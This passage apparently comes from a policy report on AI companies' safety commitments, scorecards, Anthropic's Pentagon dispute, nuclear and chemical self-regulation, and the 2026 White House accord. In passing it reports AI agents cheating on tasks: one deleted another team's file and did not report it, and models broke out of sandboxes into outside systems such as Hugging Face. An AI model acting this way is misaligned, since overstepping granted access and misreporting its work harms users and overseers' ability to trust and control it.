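Anthropic's third version also starts with weaker safeguards, which the company will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Under the earlier policy, it would have started with strong safeguards and weakened them if others did not keep up. If every company took the new approach, all of them could wait indefinitely for another to move first, even if each was willing to match a stricter rival.

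The policy now also makes it safer for a company to go first, because Anthropic promises a significant effort to match any competitor that has more effective safeguards, provided there is strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable. In the two-company example, a believable promise to match raises *p*, the chance that the other company will join a cautious leader. The promise's value depends on how Anthropic interprets "comparable", and a rival would have to reveal enough about its safeguards to show that they were better.

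Anthropic (2026) lists four more versions of the policy after the February rewrite, the latest in force since 8 July. The company has also replaced some promises with public goals and grades its own progress toward them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records its October announcement that it had met one of these goals early by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards.

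Nine months after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic put off the main training of its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns, Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Both companies slowed down, at least for a few weeks or months, without needing a rival to promise the same.

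### Conviction, government pressure or marketing

A company that copies a safety framework because it believes in it should keep the expensive parts even when outsiders can't check. If it mainly wants to satisfy governments, it will probably publish near official deadlines and do little beyond what officials ask. If it wants good publicity, it has most reason to copy the parts outsiders can see, such as a long document, and to spend less on hidden ones, such as internal security.

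Judging by the dates, government pressure seems to have mattered a great deal to the companies that published in February 2025. The dates are less informative about the earliest followers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which might each have been responding to Anthropic, to governments or to both. OpenAI published its framework within three months of Anthropic's and before the Seoul promise, but the British government had asked leading companies that autumn to publish their safety policies ahead of its AI summit. Google DeepMind published days before the Seoul summit.

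Spending on safety is better evidence of cooperation than timing is. Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate scientists, so a company that runs them is doing more than advertising. But classifiers also protect the company from scandal and lawsuits, and the report that other companies have adopted them comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that other companies follow its example.

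The delays in 2026 were a greater sacrifice than publishing a document, and Lotz reports that both companies acknowledged that slowing down put them at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI had a security failure to deal with, which explains its delay without any need for admiration as a motive. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. But OpenAI delayed first, which gives little support to a simple account in which Anthropic leads and everyone else follows. Both companies also faced the same public worries about losing control of AI.

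Another test is whether a practice lasts, which corresponds to *s* in the model of Henrich and colleagues. Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 gave its rivals an excuse to weaken their own promises, as Williams and Freund feared. A rival that kept a stricter promise than Anthropic's afterward would give better evidence of conviction than one that adopted a framework when frameworks were fashionable.

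This test is harder to apply now that laws require safety frameworks, because a company that publishes one may only be obeying the law. The laws are mostly good for public safety, since they can preserve a practice after admiration for its inventor fades. But companies still write much of the content themselves, so the strictness of the frameworks still depends partly on conviction.

### Admiration for powerful models

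Researchers and customers admire AI companies mainly for what their models can do. Fijian villagers also learned about fishing from the best yam grower, but they were much keener to learn about yams. If AI companies are similar, they may copy some of a successful rival's caution but more of its methods for building powerful models. If the rival has both a safety framework and a rapid series of releases, competitors may also conclude that the releases explain its success.

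Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence induces others to join that race as well as the race to the top. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, partly because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. He also points to Amodei's admission that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company not in the lead.

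How much influence a company would lose by coming second therefore matters, but nobody has measured it. A careful company could slow down and still set an example if admired researchers would join it despite its slightly weaker models. If they all want to work on the most powerful model, a company that slows down may lose the prestige it needs to persuade others.

Companies can also use the prestige they earn from powerful models to argue for restraint. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and within two days the leaders of some of the world's largest AI companies had joined him (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described this as a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Agreeing in public takes little effort, and rivals can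 copy Anthropic's announcement of a 14-day wait more easily than they can check that Anthropic waits.

Caution would spread more readily if it brought prestige. The gold stars in the trivia experiment were unrelated to cooperation, yet they made players more willing to lead and others more willing to follow. Universities and professional associations could honour engineers who find a serious flaw in time to stop a release. Such an award would go to the right people only if companies were willing to reveal how close they had come to releasing a dangerous model.

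## AI companies' records on their promises and what a bad record costs

Others can reward a careful AI company, or avoid a careless one, only if they can tell the two apart. Since 2023, AI companies have made enough public promises for researchers to check some of them. A few disputes have shown what staff, customers, investors and governments do when they dislike a company's conduct.

### Sixteen companies and eight promises

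In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed up that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), to protect the weights of unreleased models, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. There were no penalties for breaking the promises, and the White House set up no way to monitor compliance.

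Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. For the promise to protect model weights, for example, they asked whether the company describes its cybersecurity for the weights, has a programme to detect insiders who might steal them, and limits access to the staff who need it. A company earned a point for each question if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence to answer yes. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

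OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, and the average was 53%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average score was 17%, eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, and none earned all three points. Only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk named in the promise.

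The highest average score, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound. But half the companies made no such images or sound, and many of those earned the points without doing anything. Some of the zeros for protecting model weights are also misleading, because several of the companies that promised to protect them largely don't develop models.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company with excellent security gets zero if it publishes nothing about it, and a good published policy can earn full marks even if the company ignores it. Only one of the eight promises was about reporting to the public, so a company could keep the other seven in private and still score badly. Publishing too much about security could also help thieves. But Wang and colleagues point out that, for each of the three security questions, at least one company met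 the criterion, which suggests that the others could safely reveal more.

The scoring also gave companies credit for an action even when they did something else that undermined it. For example, Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better before it signed.

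Two of the researchers independently answered every question for every company, using the same evidence. Before discussing their answers, they agreed on 363 of the 480, or about three in four. Customers, who have less time and no agreed list of questions, would probably disagree more often.

### How far the scorecards agree

A bad reputation does the most harm when everyone agrees on who deserves it. Three newer scorecards give a rough check of whether observers of AI companies agree.

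In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and Elon Musk's xAI fell from fourth to seventh. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received an F.

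*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about topics such as training data, testing and use. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three years, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, partly because the researchers had raised the standard for several indicators.

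The table ranks five well-known developers against one another on these two scorecards and on the White House promises.

| | Wang and colleagues (evidence to 2024) | Wan and colleagues (2025) | Future of Life Institute (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Anthropic | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Google | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd |
| Meta | 4th | 4th | 4th |
| xAI | not scored | 5th | 5th |

The scorecards place the same companies at the bottom but differ on the top three. A customer would therefore get much the same advice from each about which of these companies to avoid as the most careless, but not about which to reward as the most careful. Results for other companies are less consistent. IBM was far ahead on transparency but scored only 53% on the White House promises, and DeepSeek was in the middle group on transparency but got an F for safety.

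The agreement among the three rankings is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all three rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves. All three could rate a company too highly if it published impressive documents but behaved badly.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the testing company launched in December 2026, includes a direct test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

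InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. These results fit the other rankings fairly well. But another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the worst rate of all at 62.8%, nearly eight times Gemini 4 Neon's, so a customer who relied on Google's reputation as a company would learn little about either model.

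A good test result is also weak evidence of how a company has behaved in the past. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Four months later, OpenAI released the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. Whether observers should now think well or badly of OpenAI depends on how much weight they give the break-in, which a scorecard can't determine.

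Observers can also define cheating differently. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute uses an automated monitor to detect this behaviour and treats the results as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss some cases. Gray Swan also counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, which takes more judgement to identify.

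### What staff, customers and investors have done

Employees can punish a company by leaving or speaking out. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Within about a week, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. It also released most former employees from the agreements.

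That same month Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned and said publicly that the company had put new products ahead of safety. OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023, but Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough. He soon joined Anthropic.

The exit agreements are a rare case in which a scandal quickly changed a company's rules. The change was also easy to make, since OpenAI gave up only a threat that it said it had never carried out. A company would more strongly resist pressure to stop skipping safety tests, because skipping them saves time and money. Still, letting former employees speak makes outsiders more likely to hear about other broken promises, which raises the detection rate *p* in the earlier inequality.

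Such agreements continued elsewhere despite this example. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which undermined an otherwise reasonable whistleblower policy.

Business customers seem to have more influence over disclosure than ordinary users do. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan and colleagues gave the highest scores to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to businesses. The four business-focused companies scored about five times as many points on average as the other nine for disclosing the data, labour and computing power behind their models. A business that plans to build products on a model can ask hard questions before it signs a contract.

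Customers may not fully explain the scores, since Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored in the middle. The top three are also not competing to build the most capable models, so they may have fewer secrets worth keeping. All five frontier developers that belong to the industry's main association ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one.

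Investors have shown less sign of paying for caution. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must file before they first sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, counted about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing, including that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, which limits how far insurers could charge careless companies in advance for their risks.

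Anthropic's S-1 has a long list of risks, but Mowshowitz (2026) thinks in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, Anthropic probably doubts that investors would pay more for shares in a company that makes such sacrifices. But lawyers also write these filings to protect the company from lawsuits, so the wording is weak evidence of what investors want.

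The leading AI developers have mostly followed one another in weakening their safety promises, although rivals could in theory punish a developer that does so. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. Some now make their pledges depend on what competitors do, which resembles the contagious punishment in Kandori's model.

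### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The US government's dispute with Anthropic shows that a powerful buyer can also punish a company for keeping limits on the use of its product. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two then disagreed about how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States.

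Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights. The first is a safety argument in the ordinary sense, but the second is about civil liberties, so the dispute was only partly about a safety norm.

After the talks failed in February 2026, President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which restricts the use of its models in military work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

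Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

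In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that an "overly constrained" model would shut down during a military operation. It also rejected the retaliation claim. By late October, Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

The standing rule requires telling a justified refusal from an unjustified one, which can be hard. Courts with access to extensive evidence disagreed about whether the department had punished Anthropic for its opinions or avoided an unreliable supplier, and ordinary customers would find it even harder to tell.

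Anthropic's critics also disagreed about what it had done wrong. The government considered it too restrictive towards the military, while the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute criticized it for "questionable military engagements", despite its limits on weapons and surveillance. A company cannot earn a good reputation with both audiences if one wants fewer restrictions and the other wants more.

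Anthropic also could not count on its competitors to refuse the work. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned earlier bans on military uses and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. With so many possible suppliers, the department could drop one with less harm to itself.

### How large the losses are

Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation. It was suing the government at the time, so it had a reason to emphasize the damage. But even $2 billion would be ten times the value of its Pentagon contract, so if the claim is roughly right, most of the loss came from other buyers.

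Some of those buyers may have been contractors that had to obey Hegseth's order, and others may have stayed away to avoid trouble. As Nolan reports, Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, and that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the lawsuits ended. Critics of a careless developer can seldom do damage on this scale, because they cannot make other customers join in.

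If the discount factor δ is 0.9 and a company loses *L* each year, the losses in the earlier inequality add up to 9*L*. The table shows the most a company could gain from breaking a promise and still be deterred by that loss.

| Business lost each year | If discovery is certain | If the chance of discovery is one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.18 billion |
| $2 billion | $18 billion | $1.8 billion |
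| $10 billion | $90 billion | $9 billion |

The first row assumes that a developer loses a contract as large as Anthropic's every year. The second is closer to the loss that Anthropic describes, although nobody knows how much of that business would be lost permanently. Both losses are much larger than New York's maximum fine of $3 million, but they might still be too small to deter a company that expected to gain several months on its rivals by skipping tests that outsiders could not observe.

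These calculations also assume that customers punish a company for breaking a promise, whereas Anthropic lost business for refusing to give up its limits. Suppose a company in that position would regain business worth *G* a year by giving in, but would lose *L* a year in support from researchers and customers who admire its limits. Discovery is certain because everyone would see it give in. If both effects begin at once and last equally long, the company gains by keeping its limits only if *L* is greater than *G*.

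If only the Pentagon contract had been at stake, *G* would have been at most $0.2 billion a year. The order to contractors made *G* much larger. The San Francisco ruling reduced it again by blocking that order, so the courts helped protect a company that kept its limits.

Nobody has measured the *L* on the other side. Some people presumably joined Anthropic or bought its products because it refused the department's terms, but others may have done so because they liked its models. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's very fast growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 and thinks it probably picked up again in the fourth. Those figures reflect new models, competition and other factors as well as the dispute.

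Wealth also helps a company withstand punishment. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. A $2 billion loss would be about 1.5% of its cash, so Anthropic can afford to wait. Wealth helped Anthropic keep its limits, but it would also help a careless developer ignore its critics.

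The cash protects Anthropic less than it appears to, because the company has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power and will need more. With such large bills, it depends on future customers and investors. It may therefore care about its reputation with them, but it also has a strong reason to release its next model quickly.

### Whether a bad record changes safety practice

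A scorecard can make companies reveal more, at least for a while. For the 2024 transparency index, researchers asked companies to submit reports and spent months discussing them with employees. Companies published new information relevant to 16.6 indicators on average, and every company also ranked in 2023 revealed something new. Some of the new information was fairly trivial, such as confirmation that a company had used no human labour to create its training data.

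In 2025 only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic and Mistral had submitted reports in 2024 but left the researchers to prepare theirs in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it remained near the top of the ranking. Companies evidently did not expect to lose much by revealing less.

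Safety grades may also rise for reasons other than the pressure of being graded. Meta rose two places in the Future of Life Institute's ranking, and the reviewers praised the additional detail in its safety framework. But Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached, so Meta would have had a reason to improve its framework even if nobody had graded it.

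Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published full frameworks by June 2026, despite failing grades for existential safety. All three are Chinese and probably had less to fear from American and European deadlines. A rough comparison with the companies that did publish full frameworks suggests that the law influenced those companies more than their grades did. Mistral fits this explanation less well, because it is based in the European Union and had no full framework either, although the Commission could not enforce its rules until August.

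Poor grades also did not stop the leading companies from weakening their promises to pause. The reviewers' first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse this change. Anthropic had ranked first in the previous edition, and it ranked first again despite weakening its promise. A company with a wide lead in a ranking can lower its standards without losing its place, particularly if its rivals lower theirs too.

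Rankings may work better through outsiders who use them than through the companies themselves. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's finding that a similar ranking of technology and telecommunications companies gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. On this view, a low grade matters once a campaigner, journalist or legislator acts on it. According to Wan and colleagues, the first transparency index influenced the disclosure rules in the EU's AI Act.

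Gray Swan's ranking is too new to have changed any company's behaviour, but developers have other reasons to reduce cheating. InternetUA describes Anthropic's finding that models which learn to cheat during training go on to misbehave in more serious ways. Cheating also makes an AI agent less useful. A business that asks an agent to free up disk space does not want it to delete another team's files, even if nobody there has read a safety ranking. But the business might never notice that the developer secured its model weights poorly or left out a test for biological weapons.

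## Industry bodies, audits and the 2026 White House accord

Customers can't inspect a developer's security or check that it ran every test it promised, but an industry body can make inspection a condition of membership. Inspections make broken promises more likely to be found, and a shared record lets every member learn about them. If the body can also expel violators, and expulsion means losing insurance or a licence, even a rich company has reason to comply. Few industry bodies have all these powers. The American nuclear and chemical industries each set up a self-regulation programme after a disaster, with very different results.

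### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania. Nine months after the accident, US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants.

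*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes how this worked. Every utility with a reactor joined INPO. Teams that included staff borrowed from other utilities regularly visited each plant, watched people work for about two weeks, and graded the plant. At a yearly meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives each utility's score by name, so executives with low scores were exposed in front of the people whose respect they probably valued most.

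The executives also had reasons to care about each other's plants. An accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. Federal law also requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The limit on this contribution was $5 million per reactor at the time of Three Mile Island, and Congress raised it to $63 million in 1988. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

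Peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing letter about its management, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. By then the plant was earning nothing and could not restart without the regulator's consent.

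The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. The drop wasn't all due to INPO, because the federal regulator also tightened its rules after the accident. Neither INPO nor the regulator prevented a near-disaster at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid.

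INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential. Plant staff may be franker with inspectors as a result, but people who live near a plant can't find out its grade. INPO has therefore relied on reputation among a few dozen executives much more than on reputation with the public.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical industry association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and required its members to join. Members promised to follow codes on issues such as pollution, accidents and transport. In the programme's first decade, however, they assessed their own progress, and the association neither required outside inspections nor expelled companies for breaking the codes.

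*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies, using data on about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996. Members started out polluting more than comparable companies and then improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

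In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the effect of joining from differences in the kind of company that joins. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of the average decline.

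However, a companion study by the same two researchers, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that membership reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. This is probably because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. Responsible Care may have helped companies do what was already in their interest. An AI industry body without penalties might similarly reduce embarrassing break-ins by AI agents but do little about risks that fall mostly on outsiders.

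A weak programme can even relieve pressure on an industry. Barnett and King (2008) found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that, once Responsible Care existed, an accident at one chemical company hurt the others' share prices less. Investors apparently saw membership as a sign of safety, although members' pollution did little to justify that view.

Expulsion also affects who joins, because a careless company has less reason to join a group that might publicly throw it out. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four industry programmes. Responsible Care attracted companies that polluted more than their peers, while a forestry programme that had expelled members attracted cleaner ones.

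INPO had advantages that AI developers lack. In the 1980s most American utilities were regional monopolies, so they could share methods without helping a competitor, and they could usually recover the expense from their customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and an inspector borrowed from a rival might learn valuable secrets.

### What the six companies signed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that three of the companies had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their tests.

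webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which has the formal title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
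2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they accepted that turning the promises into law might eventually make sense. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", contained no penalties or deadlines.

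Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the accord's main architect, according to reports that Stan (2026) summarized in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. He circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

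Their absence doesn't prove that they wanted weaker rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, which is far stricter than the accord. Microsoft also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. Four of the accord's signatories (Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed them too, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

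On 3 December the White House published dates for the accord's promises, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The December list names Elon Musk's SpaceX instead of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
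| End of December 2026 | Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Aim for independent board members to have met and reviewed its compliance |

Outsiders will easily see whether a company has announced a roadmap, but they will find it harder to judge whether the new team has any influence. The last promise is only to "aim" to hold a meeting, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors will also be in place up to a month before the minimum standards are. Because those standards are internal, each auditor may end up checking a company against rules it wrote itself.

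### The case for the accord and its weaknesses

The accord has produced dates in about two months, while Congress has no agreed bill. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post on the libertarian Cato Institute's blog, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but notes that questions remain. A company can start hiring an auditor before lawmakers define every term, and six companies that adopt the same structure can compare their experience more easily.

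The board committee could matter most. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Employees with a similar warning could now take it to directors who do not report to those executives. This would help only if the directors were truly independent and knew enough to understand the warning.

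A voluntary promise can also have legal consequences. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers, and securities law forbids them to mislead investors. A company that announced it had hired an independent auditor, then hid the auditor's findings while assuring customers that its controls worked, could be breaking either law. However, Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces much of this consumer law, when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

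The accord's supporters disagree about how much more the industry needs to do. Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei stressed that the accord was only a start. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. Critics can also point out that the accord has little in common with the nuclear industry's system.

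| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a member? | INPO staff and people from other utilities | The member itself | An auditor the member hires |
| Who sees the results? | INPO, and chief executives see the grades | The member and its association | The member's board committee |
| What happens to a violator? | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, and possible closure by the regulator | Usually nothing | No penalty specified |
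| Do members pay for each other's accidents? | Yes, by law | Only through the industry's reputation | Only through the industry's reputation |

The second row would be the easiest to change. None of the four layers requires a company to show an audit to its rivals, its customers or the public. If the six chief executives had to read one another's audits, a poor result would embarrass the company in front of the people best able to understand the findings. The companies could first remove technical secrets and details that would help hackers.

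### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls this a critical gap in the accord, noting that nobody has defined who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from strict standards. An auditor might check controls it helped design, or accept a contract that leaves out the greatest dangers. Customers could then mistake a favourable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system.

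*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how much these arrangements can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers left some factories under this system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

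Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Factories under the new system then polluted less, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without repeat measurements or bonuses.

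Measuring smoke is also much easier than deciding whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. Two honest auditors might disagree about the model, so a second opinion would be weaker evidence that the first auditor had been lenient. AI developers could still pay into a common fund and let a neutral body assign the auditors. INPO works in a similar way, since its members pay it dues and it sends inspectors to all of them.

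An auditor with more clients has more to lose if it is caught being lenient. Suppose an auditor has *n* equally profitable clients, and one will leave if it gets an honest but unfavourable report. If the auditor is lenient, it keeps that client but has a probability *q* of being caught and losing all *n*. Honesty is more profitable when *q* > 1/*n*. That threshold is 5% for an auditor with twenty clients and 50% for an auditor with two. Only six companies have signed the accord, so an auditor that specializes in frontier developers can't have many clients.

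Having many clients may not be enough to keep an auditor honest. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had more than two thousand publicly traded clients when it approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron, and the scandal destroyed the firm in 2002. Enron had paid it $52 million in 2000, about half of it for consulting. The firm had far more to lose than it could gain from Enron, but the partners who worked with Enron depended heavily on it. An AI auditor should therefore not sell other services to a developer it audits, and it should protect employees who report bad news about its largest client.

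### A standards body or licensed verifiers

AI developers already have an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes advice on testing, funds safety research and helps members share information. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. That should help other developers learn from incidents comparable to the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. But unlike INPO, the Forum does not inspect its members, and it does not publish a record of which members have kept their promises.

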